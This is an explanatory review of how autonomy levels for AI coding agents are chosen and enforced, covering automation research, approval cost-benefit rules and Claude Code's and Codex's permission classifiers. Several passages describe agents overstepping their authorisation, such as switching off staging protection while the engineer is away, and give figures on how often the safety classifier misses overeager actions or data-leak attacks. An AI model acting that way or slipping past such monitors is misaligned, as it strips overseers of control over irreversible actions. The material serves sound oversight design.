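The same laboratory found a problem with using performance to trigger changes in automation. Its system raised the level of automation when an operator did badly and lowered it when she did well. But performance at a high level partly reflected the automation's help, and it seldom met the threshold for lowering the level. The level rose more often than it fell, and people spent more time at the level where complacency was most likely. The researchers then made it easier for the level to fall than to rise. This kept people at lower levels, and they still analyzed images faster and more accurately than with a constant level.

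A company that raises its agents' limits after a good quarter could make a similar mistake. The good results may be due to engineers checking the agents closely, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would do without those checks.

### Experiments on who should make the change

In a 2012 study summarised by Ruff and Calhoun, Kidwell and colleagues had each participant supervise several simulated drones under two arrangements. In some trials the system adjusted the automation of an image-analysis task according to the operator's performance, and in others the operator could adjust it at any time. When operators had control, they did slightly better at a separate task, noticing changes on the display, but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level of automation kept operators alert but also gave them extra work.

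Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level of autonomy, at which the system went ahead unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones chose a level that required their consent. The choice of level may therefore reflect temperament as well as the demands of the task.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues found more support for system-initiated change in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006). In one experiment, a system switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control based on participants' brain activity. In another, participants switched it themselves. Those who controlled the automation managed resources less well and reported a higher workload. Participants were also more aware of the instrument settings with the brain-based system than with the manual one.

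In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, 27 people assembled a gearbox with a robot. The robot's speed adjusted automatically to how close they were to it, stayed constant, or was set by them with buttons. People were fastest with the automatic adjustment and reported being more absorbed in the work. Those who used the buttons felt more autonomous but found the task more demanding. In this small, exploratory study, neither automatic adjustment nor button control was consistently better.

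These three comparisons mostly show that controlling the level takes work, but their results differ on whether the extra involvement is worth it. Another recent experiment suggests a compromise in which the system proposes and the person consents. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a set of simultaneous tasks, with a system that offered automation based on a model of their workload. In some sessions the aviators could accept or decline the automation, and in others it switched on automatically. When handovers were voluntary, the aviators understood the situation much better and their trust in the automation was better calibrated. The handover method accounted for a large share of the variation in comprehension (η² = 0.58, where 1 would be all of it).

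The experiment also varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and why. Contrary to expectation, the explanations increased the aviators' workload, and the best overall combination was a voluntary handover with no explanation. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of earlier studies, by contrast associates healthier trust with changes that users can see and quickly override. An explanation takes time to read, which may matter more to a busy aviator than to an engineer who can choose when to read it.

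### From simulators to engineering with AI agents

All of these experiments measured people who stayed at the controls, whereas an engineer may start an agent and leave. The simulator tasks repeated every few minutes and had known answers, so a computer could immediately detect a lapse in someone's monitoring. A poor code review may go unnoticed for months, if it is ever noticed, which makes the engineer's performance a much less practical trigger.

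The automation in these studies also did a narrow job and failed in ways the experimenters had planned. A language-model agent can fail by misunderstanding the request, and its work may look plausible even to someone who watched it closely. Ten minutes of reading gauges gave people practice at the task they then had to monitor, whereas ten minutes of writing code by hand may make an engineer more alert without making her better at spotting that a billing program needs `fax_number`.

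Some findings depend less on the setting. People tend to stop checking automation that has seemed reliable, and managing the level of automation takes attention. Both are reasonable to expect among engineers, but the size of the effects and the useful intervals could be quite different.

Research closer to engineering has so far relied mainly on opinions. For *Adapt and Overcome*, 103 participants judged ten written scenarios about an AI teammate in incident response (dealing with failures or attacks in computer systems), and the researchers interviewed 22 of them. They concluded that a team could set the AI's autonomy for each phase of the work, according to how predictable the tasks are and how formal the procedures are. The study is useful evidence of what people think they would accept, but it cannot show whether they would notice an agent's mistakes.

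### The dispute over who should change the level

The case for system-initiated change is strongest when the person is too busy to manage it. A pilot with an engine on fire needs help but has no attention to spare for the settings of her automation. Feigh and colleagues compare a good adaptive system to a skilled assistant who sees what is needed without being asked. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* adds that the system should hand work back when things become quiet, because people who have too little to do also lose track of the situation.

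Another advantage with AI agents is how quickly a harness can restrict them. If an agent starts deleting files it shouldn't touch, the harness can cut off its permissions before an engineer has read the first line of output.

Critics first object that an adaptive system is unpredictable. The user has to guess what it will do next, and its estimate of what she needs may be wrong. Feigh and colleagues give the example of a pilot who needs the nearest landing sites during an engine failure, but the system shows her minor weather updates. For an engineer, a harness that suddenly requires approval for every command could be just as badly timed.

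Changing the level of autonomy also makes it easier to lose track of the current level. Ruff and Calhoun describe mode errors, in which an operator acts on a false belief about how the automation is set. In their drone experiments, people did better when two consecutive tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. They warn that fine adjustments during a mission could cancel out the benefit of the automation. An engineer might approve a plan believing that the agent will stop before production, when the harness has already removed that check because of the agent's good record. The same problem occurs when people change the level themselves, since they forget what they have switched off, but they at least knew about the change when they made it.

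The deepest disagreement is about authority. In *Situational Adaptive Autonomy in Human-AI Cooperation* (2023), Salikutluk, Frodl and colleagues propose that an AI system should lower its autonomy when it is uncertain or not competent enough, and may raise it when the person seems unavailable and only immediate action can keep the task from failing. They planned to test this on a robot that sorts boxes, where the stakes are low. In the database example, an agent following the same rule might switch off the protection on staging because the engineer was at lunch and the trial run was about to fail.

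In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman argue that people should keep this authority by delegating explicitly, as they do with human subordinates. The person decides how much to delegate and in how much detail, and the automation works within those limits. In *Delegation Architectures*, an earlier paper on military drones, Miller distinguishes five ways of delegating. The table pairs these with instructions from the database example.

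| What the supervisor gives | Example | What the subordinate must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Get rid of the fax number column" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | "Edit the code, test it, then open a pull request" | Follow the plan, or report that it can't |
| A prohibition | "Don't change shared settings" | Avoid the action if possible, or report |
| A requirement | "Rename the column a month before deleting it" | Include the action, or report |
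| A policy | "Losing customer data is worse than finishing late" | Choose the best action by that standard |

The first row explains much of the staging change. An agent given only a goal can choose any means, including turning off a protection. Adding the prohibition removes that option without requiring the engineer to approve anything during the work.

Miller's "playbook" lets a supervisor delegate without writing long instructions. The supervisor picks a standard mission, much as a coach calls a play, and adds as much detail as she wants. A planning program fills in the rest and reports if the plan is impossible, for example because a target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. In the prototype, a supervisor could create a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

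This answers the objections about unpredictability and authority well, but delegating still takes work. Miller and Parasuraman argue from their analysis and a prototype that the workload would be manageable. However, the slower image analysis in Kidwell and colleagues' study and the higher workload in Bailey and colleagues' experiment suggest that delegating does add a burden. The playbook also depended on a shared model of the tasks, so that terms like "ingress" and "attack" meant the same thing to both sides. Engineers can instruct a language-model agent in ordinary English, which is much easier to write, but there is no guarantee that the agent will interpret "shared settings" as the engineer does.

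Opinion among human-factors researchers may be moving towards delegation. Gloria Calhoun, a co-author of the 2012 comparison, argued in 2022 for giving priority to human-initiated change. According to *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, she also found ten times as many publications on system-initiated change as on human-initiated change, so the balance of published work is weak evidence of which is better.

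In engineering with AI agents, whether the harness or the engineer should control a change in the agent's autonomy level seems to depend more on the direction of the change than on a general preference for either. If the harness lowers the level by mistake, the engineer usually loses time and is interrupted. If it raises the level by mistake, it can remove the only check before an irreversible command. This is a reason to let the harness lower the level by itself but have it propose any increase and wait for the engineer's consent. This rule would not work for a pilot who needs the automation to take over within seconds, but an engineer can usually let a task such as a migration wait until she is available.

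## How to choose the level for a task

Even if a harness may lower an agent's autonomy on its own but not raise it, someone still has to choose the starting level. For a single action, the choice is mostly between letting the agent go ahead and making it ask first. Asking takes the engineer's attention and helps only if she notices what is wrong, so it is more worthwhile for some actions than others.

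### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out this kind of choice for a much simpler assistant, Microsoft's LookOut. LookOut read the emails its user opened and could show her calendar or draft an appointment. It estimated the probability that she wanted this, using a model initially trained on about 1,000 messages. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or went ahead.

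To choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz compared their expected utilities. Let *a* be what the user loses when the program does something she doesn't want, and *b* what she gains when it does something she does want. Acting is better when the probability that she wants it is above

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If opening a calendar window scores −1 when the user doesn't want it and +3 when she does, the program should open it when the probability that she wants it is above 25%. If she is concentrating on other work, an unwanted window might score −3, which raises the threshold to 50%. The program can also ask her first, which is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than doing what she wanted. With this third option, there are typically two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

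An engineer has usually requested the task herself, so with an AI agent the main uncertainty is whether a particular action will do damage. Four quantities are enough for a simple rule in the same spirit:

- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful;
- *L* is the loss if it is;
- *q* is the chance that a person who is asked would catch the problem;
- *c* is the cost of asking.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the engineer pays *c*, and the harm still happens when she misses the problem, which adds *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

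$$c + p(1-q)L < pL, \quad \text{or} \quad pqL > c$$

The rule assumes that a mistake does no harm once the engineer catches it, that she never refuses a harmless action, and that the action is worth doing. If the loss that remains after asking is greater than the benefit of the action, the agent can still take Horvitz's third option and do nothing.

### Three actions from the database example

The values in this table are invented for illustration. The engineer catches half of all harmful actions (*q* = 0.5), and each question costs $5 of her time.

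| Action | *p* | *L* | Loss that asking prevents, on average (*pqL*) | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 0.0005 | $200 | $0.05 | No |
| Changing shared staging settings | 0.001 | $20,000 | $10 | Yes |
| Dropping the production column | 0.02 | $50,000 | $500 | Yes |

Asking about the tests would cost a hundred times what it saves. Asking about the staging change is barely worth the cost. If the engineer caught only one harmful change in five, asking would prevent an average loss of $4, which is less than it costs to ask. The value of *q* therefore matters a good deal, and researchers can measure it.

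For the production column, asking is worthwhile even if she would catch only one mistake in 200, but it gives poor protection. With *q* at 0.5, an expected loss of $500 remains after she has answered the prompt. An unused column costs almost nothing to keep, so the agent shouldn't remove it this way unless removing it is worth more than $505 to the company.

Nobody knows that the chance of a harmful staging change is exactly 0.001. LookOut let users set the two thresholds themselves, though Horvitz notes that any such threshold implies a view of the costs and benefits. An engineering team can similarly start with an approval rule and work out what would justify it. With these costs, requiring approval for every staging change makes sense only if more than one change in 2,000 is harmful. The team may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than to estimate *p* from scratch.

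### Reducing the loss or the chance of harm

A team can change the action instead of having the agent ask more often. If the script only renames the column at first, a mistake might cause a morning of failed invoices and a loss of $2,000 instead of $50,000. Asking would then prevent an average loss of $20. If an automatic check also searches every project in the company for `fax_number`, *p* might fall from 0.02 to 0.002, and asking would prevent an average loss of only $2. The agent could then rename the column without asking.

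Deleting the renamed column a month later is a separate decision. The potential loss is again $50,000, so going ahead without asking is justified only if the chance of harm is below one in 5,000. A month without failures is some evidence that nothing needs the column, but a program that runs once a year might not have failed yet.

Automatic tests reduce *p* only for the kinds of failure they cover, and they may also reduce *q*. Mistakes that get past good tests tend to be less obvious, and a reviewer may miss them too. A team that adds tests should therefore be careful about assuming that its reviewers will still catch half of the remaining mistakes.

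Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for software engineers, that reversibility and the available checks matter more than how serious a task sounds. For example, a payment system rewrite with strong tests and a clean way to undo it can justify more autonomy than a documentation job with no reliable source to check against. He suggests asking how quickly the team would notice a mistake, how cleanly it could undo the work, and what would prove that the work is right. The rule leaves out how quickly the team would notice a mistake, though this affects *L*, since a broken invoice program does more damage in a month than in an hour.

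### Autonomy earned by record

A team can also estimate *p* from the agent's record. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

About 300 runs without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same formula to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases without a particular complication. One failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

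Together with the asking rule, this shows how much evidence each action would need before the agent could stop asking:

| Action | Asking stops paying when *p* is below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| Changing shared staging settings | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Dropping the production column | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |

An agent can run 60 sets of tests in a few days, but few companies drop 15,000 production database columns. An agent's track record can therefore justify autonomy for frequent, low-stakes actions, but it will rarely be enough by itself for the actions that worry people most.

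The formula also requires independent events with a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook. A new model breaks the constant-probability condition. It may be better than the old one on average and still mishandle a command that the old one got right, so the earlier runs no longer measure its failure rate. A new kind of task has the same effect, since 300 clean edits to web forms reveal little about database migrations. Similar runs also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Making the same small edit in 300 nearly identical files is closer to passing one test than 300.

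Teams can also miscount failures. If the engineer refuses a harmful command, the run ends without damage, but the record should still show that the agent failed. A run that broke the billing program may appear successful until someone prints an invoice.

The bound is also a pessimistic value for *p* in the asking rule. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on it can be incoherent and that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. An action with 30 clean runs gets a bound ten times as high as one with 300, even if both are equally safe. The higher bound is a reason to collect more runs before raising the level, but it doesn't show that the first action is more dangerous.

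GitLab, which sells a software development platform, advises companies to require a set success rate over enough instances before giving an agent more freedom. That rate should depend on the loss from a failure, since 99% would be good for draft comments but terrible for migrations. GitLab also suggests that once a step passes, reviewers should regularly ask why it hasn't been given more autonomy. This shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep the limits, which seems risky when the threshold doesn't account for the size of the loss. GitLab's warning that an approval step nobody really uses is worse than none fits the rule better, because if *q* is zero, the company incurs *c* without preventing any loss.

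### Writing the decision down

A team that has chosen its levels needs to record them somewhere more visible than the agent's instructions. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose two documents. The team completes the first, the Agency Justification Record, before it decides to build an agent. A task is a good candidate if it meets most of these criteria:

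- nobody can fix the number or order of the steps in advance;
- the work involves ambiguous or unstructured material;
- the system must act across several other systems;
- someone can check progress before harm occurs;
- the team can limit the harm, for example with a sandbox or approvals;
- the agent should beat a simpler alternative by a margin the team sets beforehand.

The paper applies six criteria to two cases. A system that coordinates hospital discharges meets all six, the last of which requires it to cut delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. An agent that comments on code changes fails the first three and the last, because its steps are predictable, its material is structured, it only reads code, and its expected gain is small. The recorded decision is to use a fixed program that calls a language model instead.

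Some conditions, including irreversible or high-stakes actions, rule out using an agent regardless of other factors. Applied strictly, this rule would also exclude the hospital system. Arora and colleagues address this by prohibiting the system's riskiest actions, such as signing discharge orders. An agent can likewise be prohibited from deleting the production column.

If the team goes ahead, it writes an Agentic Delegation Policy. This has six parts, and its section on authority sorts actions into an autonomous tier, an advisory tier that needs approval, and a prohibited tier. A policy for the database example might look like this:

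| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Remove `fax_number` from the code and prepare the migration; stop after two failed trial runs |
| Authority | Autonomous: read code, edit the working copy, run tests. Advisory: change staging settings, rename the production column. Prohibited: delete production data |
| Information and memory | May read every project in the company; may not keep customer records |
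| Coordination | Ask the owner of any other project that mentions the column |
| Assurance | Log every command; before use, test whether the agent can get round the prohibition |
| Evolution | After a change of model, test the limits again and restart the count of clean runs |

The purpose section includes conditions for stopping because, as Arora and colleagues point out, letting an agent keep trying is a decision about what it may do. In the database example, such a condition might have prevented the staging change. The harness has to enforce the policy's limits. Osmani recommends a shorter contract for each run, with many of the same entries plus a limit on time and spending.

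Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but have not yet tested either document on a real system. The evolution section is probably the easiest to neglect, because a supplier can replace the model and every other entry will still look correct.

At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues use a simpler procedure. Reviewers first judge what the agent can do, which sets the highest level they may consider. They then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable when a person starts and controls every task, the company redesigns the application instead of deploying it.

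### Where 448 developers drew the line

Developers consider more than estimated losses when they choose a level. For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed Microsoft developers about where they did and didn't want AI in their work. They invited 8,000 people, and 1,193 responded. After removing incomplete or careless responses, people with no AI experience, and those who wrote nothing substantial, they had 448 developers and 1,535 answers about particular tasks.

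Participants rated each task for its value, how far they identified with it and enjoyed it, how accountable they felt for the result, and how much mental effort it demanded. They did not choose a level of autonomy themselves. Three language models inferred it from their written answers by following fixed rules, with a majority vote to settle disagreements. Two researchers coded the answers of 67 participants independently and agreed closely with the models. The scale had five levels:

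| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| L1. None | The AI has no role |
| L2. Decision support | The AI suggests, and the developer decides and does the work |
| L3. Consensual | The AI does the work, which takes effect only if the developer approves it |
| L4. Monitored | The AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it |
| L5. Full automation | The AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement |

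The median answer was L3, and 74% of answers were at L3 or below, with 10% at L4 and 16% at L5. Compared with development work such as coding, developers accepted less autonomy in design and planning (odds ratio 0.42) and in work such as mentoring and communication (0.33). They accepted more in testing, review and security (1.67).

Choudhuri and colleagues also modelled two steps separately: letting the AI do the work (L2 to L3) and letting it decide without required approval (L3 to L4). The table gives the odds ratio for each one-standard-deviation increase in a rating, with its 95% confidence interval. A ratio below 1 means developers were less likely to take the step as the rating rose.

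| Rating | AI may do the work | AI may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 0.82 (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identity | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |
| Task demands | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | 1.20 (1.05–1.42) |

These effects are small. If a developer had a 26% chance of letting the AI decide, that chance would fall to about 22% for a task she identified with more strongly and rise to about 30% for a more demanding one. Of the four ratings, only identity had a significant effect in the model of the overall level. Together, the measured factors, including the type of task, explained about 7% of the variation, and adding differences between individual developers raised this to 49%.

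Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability governs whether AI may act, while identity and demands govern whether it may decide. Their wording is firmer than the data justify. Accountability had a significant effect on whether AI may act and not on whether it may decide, but the two intervals overlap so much that the effect could be the same on both. The intervals for identity overlap in the same way.

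Some of the results fit the asking rule. A developer who is accountable for a failure has more to lose, so *L* is larger for her. Participants also described design mistakes as hard to reverse. The rule doesn't account for identity. A developer who likes a task may keep it even if the agent could do it safely. The effect of demands is more worrying, because developers were more willing to give up the decision on hard tasks, where a check might be most useful. Hard tasks may make approval more tiring and so raise *c*, but the agent is probably also more likely to get them wrong.

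The answers are also fairly old. The survey in *To Copilot and Beyond* is from July 2025, before many developers had used agents at work. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) argue that better models alone are unlikely to move the boundary, since developers drew it even around tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle. However, people with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, which suggests that the boundary could move as experience spreads. One survey at one company can't settle whether it will.

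### Losses that cannot be priced

The asking rule works badly for rare, severe losses. Suppose a mistaken command could cost a company $1 billion. With *q* and *c* as before, going ahead without asking would be right only if the chance of harm were below one in 100 million, and it would take about 300 million clean runs to support that. The agent should therefore ask, but the rule can't show whether the company should allow the action even with approval. With approval, the expected loss would still be $5 if *p* is one in 100 million and $500,000 if it is one in 1,000, and nobody may be able to tell which is closer. Expected loss is also of little use to a company that would not survive the first loss, and many people would object to putting a price on deaths.

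This supports fixed limits, which apply however small the estimated risk is. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, defend such a limit on broader grounds in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They compared the benefits and risks that products and research papers associate with different levels of agent, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They cite a 1980 incident in which computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

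The missile case is strong evidence for a human check when the loss would be catastrophic. The check worked because people had a second source of information, which an engineer who sees only the command she is approving doesn't have. The comparison of agents classifies them by reasoning and doesn't measure rates of harm, so it can't show how quickly risk rises from one level to the next.

It is also unclear which coding agents the proposed limit would cover. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top. An agent that writes and runs a test in a sandbox is therefore fully autonomous according to the table but not according to the definition, because the sandbox constrains it. The definition seems the better guide, and it makes the paper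 more an argument for firm constraints on coding agents than an argument against coding agents themselves.

Defenders of delegation reply that organisations already give people authority over serious matters without calculating how much harm every possible disaster would do. Understanding AI points out that employers always risk hiring someone who will pursue her own goals, and they manage that risk through supervision and limited access. Precautions also vary with the stakes. A video game startup might skip formal code review, while a large hospital system might require months of testing. Zheng and colleagues make a similar comparison with employees who can do a job alone but still need approval, or who may act only within a limited scope.

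The comparison with employees who have bounded authority is a good reply to the idea that an agent must either have a person approve everything or have no limits. It is a weaker argument against fixed limits, because bounded authority largely consists of them. A clerk who may approve payments up to $1,000 can't approve one for $50,000 because she is sure it is safe. The comparison is also imperfect because a company can run hundreds of copies of one agent, and a flaw in the model could lead them all to make the same mistake on the same day.

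The two approaches can work together if the team sets the prohibitions first. It can list the actions whose worst outcome it could not tolerate or repair, and bar the agent from them however good its record is. The team can then apply the asking rule to the rest. In the database example, deleting production data without a tested backup would go on the list, while the staging change could stay under the rule. The list will sometimes block harmless work. If a tested backup would limit the damage to an hour's repair, the team can reasonably take the action off the list.

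## How coding tools enforce and change the level

A list of prohibited actions restrains an agent only if the harness enforces it. A harness can control an agent's actions in several ways, and most coding tools combine them. The table shows what each would do if the agent in the database example tried to run the migration on the production database.

| Means | What settles the matter | What happens to the migration |
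|---|---|---|
| Manual prompt | The engineer's answer | It waits until she approves or refuses |
| Allow, ask and deny rules | A rule that someone wrote beforehand | It runs, triggers a prompt or fails, depending on the rule |
| Sandbox | The limits of a closed environment | It fails if the production database is outside |
| Permission classifier | A second model's judgement | It runs if the model concludes that she authorised it |
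| No checks | Nothing | It runs |

Prompts, rules and classifiers set the agent's autonomy. An engineer can combine any of them with a sandbox, which instead limits what the agent can access.

She usually chooses a combination by selecting a permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code:

- Manual mode lets the agent read files without asking, but little else.
- "Accept edits" also lets it edit files and run common file commands, such as copying and moving.
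- Plan mode lets it explore the project, but blocks edits until the engineer approves a plan.
- Auto mode lets it do almost anything that a permission classifier doesn't block.
- "Don't ask" allows only actions that someone approved beforehand and refuses the rest without a prompt.
- "Bypass permissions" removes nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments.

The engineer can switch between the common modes with a keystroke, which is a human-initiated change of level. Approving a plan also changes the mode, since she chooses in the same menu whether the agent continues in auto mode or asks her about each edit. Her judgement of the plan can therefore raise the agent's autonomy for actions outside the plan, such as the staging change.

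### Organisation, engineer and agent

An organisation can install managed settings that its engineers can't edit. If these include a deny rule, the harness blocks the matching action in every mode, and neither the engineer nor the agent can override it. The organisation can also choose the mode in which sessions start, but engineers can switch to any other mode it hasn't disabled.

The organisation can also write rules for the classifier in ordinary English. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a "hard deny" applies whatever the engineer has requested, while a "soft deny" doesn't apply if she has explicitly asked for the action or if an exception covers it. She can't delete the organisation's rules, but she can add her own, including exceptions that override its soft denies. For example, if a company uses a soft deny to stop agents from running migrations on Fridays, each engineer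 can change that default for herself.

The agent has the least authority over its own permissions. It can't change its permission mode when someone asks it to in the chat. In auto mode, the classifier checks the agent's attempts to edit its own configuration, even if an allow rule would normally cover them. Settings stored with a project's code can't start a session in auto mode or give the classifier new exceptions, because anyone who can change the project could then loosen the agent's limits.

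### One tool call in auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers, and the current version follows the same general order:

1. The harness applies any allow, ask or deny rule that matches the call, and lets through tools that only read. The search for `fax_number` goes ahead here.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, apart from sensitive ones such as settings, because the engineer can review and undo them with version control. The agent can change the customer form and write the migration script.
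3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most commands and web requests. The staging change and the migration both reach this tier, and both belong to categories that the classifier blocks by default.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that gives a yes or no without reasoning, and Anthropic instructs it to lean towards blocking. If the filter flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

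That material consists mainly of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool results, since a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic tried including both, and the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With only the tool calls as input, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things the user had clearly requested.

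An action counts as authorised because the user asked for it, not just because it helps with her goal. A request to clean up a repository doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the repository's shared history, and the question "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix. To allow a blocked action, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and her approval normally covers that action once. If she has told the agent to wait for her review before deploying, the restriction lasts until she lifts it, even if the agent believes she has finished reviewing.

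By this standard, the classifier should block the staging change, because the engineer never mentioned staging. The migration is harder to classify, but the classifier might reasonably treat it as authorised, because she did ask the agent to remove the column from the customer database. The classifier mainly checks whether she asked for the action, so it could apply its rules correctly and still let the agent break the billing program.

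After a block, the harness gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer approach, not another way to the same result. The engineer gets a notification and can let the agent retry. According to Anthropic, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and manual prompts return. In a scripted run, where nobody can answer prompts, the March version stopped the agent when it reached either limit, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

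This return to manual prompts is a system-initiated change. Auto mode resumes once the engineer approves the prompted action. She has consented to one command, but the harness raises the agent's autonomy for all the commands that follow. Asking her separately whether to resume auto mode would fit better with the rule that a harness should propose an increase in autonomy and wait for consent.

### How often the classifier is wrong

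Anthropic tested the classifier in March 2026 on three sets of actions. One set contained ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and another contained real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| Test set | Type of error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
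| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most wrong blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 were overeager (an invented rate), the quick filter alone would wrongly block about 850 of 10,000 actions and miss fewer than one of the ten overeager ones. With both stages, auto mode would wrongly block about 40 and miss one or two. That is roughly one more missed overeager action for every 800 wrong blocks avoided.

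A wrong block usually just makes the agent retry, so that trade is good only when the harm is small. If an overeager action could lose the company $50,000, the quick filter alone would be better unless each wrong block cost more than about $60. The right balance depends on the action, and hard denies partly reflect this by accepting more wrong blocks in exchange for firmer protection against a few kinds of harm.

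The 17% figure is also uncertain. It represents about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may not be typical, because it contains only overeager actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic also used this set when it tuned the quick filter, which could make the filter look better than it would on new cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

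These figures also help explain the limit of three consecutive blocks. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, and each error were independent, it would block three given ordinary actions in a row about once in 16 million times. A run of three therefore suggests a common cause. Anthropic's documentation says that the classifier usually lacks information about the company's systems, though the agent may also be persisting with something it shouldn't do. Returning control to a person is sensible in both cases.

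### From manual prompts to auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an optional research preview for customers on its Team plan. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, kept manual prompts for the time being.

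By late November, auto mode was the default in current versions for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider. Scripted runs still start in manual mode. So do sessions in organisations that have turned auto mode off or that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and sessions using a model that doesn't support auto mode. Engineers who had saved a different default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch.

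Here the supplier, rather than the engineer or the harness, changed the level of autonomy. An engineer who had never chosen a mode got a notice, and after that her agent could run commands it would previously have asked her to approve. She can switch back, but only if she understands what has changed.

Anthropic argued that manual approval protected people less than it appeared to. Its evidence included an experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human approvers did. Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference, because engineers may choose manual mode for riskier work and the figures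 don't show how often each kind of session gets flagged.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks in a project with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks used to fix it. But these attacks were deliberately malicious, so the results give little evidence of how often the classifier misses a well-meaning agent's overeager actions. Anthropic still advises engineers to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

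### Codex and GitLab

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access by default, and on an engineer's own computer the operating system typically confines it to the current workspace. It can edit the project and run tests without review, but must ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. In the database example, it would have to ask before making the staging change and before running the migration.

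OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends such requests to a second agent instead of the engineer. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox limits stay the same. An organisation's review policy takes precedence over an engineer's own. OpenAI requires Codex to stay in a sandbox when its own staff use it.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
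|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | A request to go beyond the sandbox or use a tool that needs approval |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning |
| After repeated refusals | Manual prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The current turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
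| If the engineer disagrees | She can approve a retry | She can approve one retry, which the reviewer may still refuse |

The second row shows a difference in design. Codex's reviewer has more evidence than Anthropic's and can occasionally run read-only checks, so it could discover that another project uses `fax_number`. But it also reads the agent's account of its actions, which Anthropic removed from its reviewer's input because the account might be misleading.

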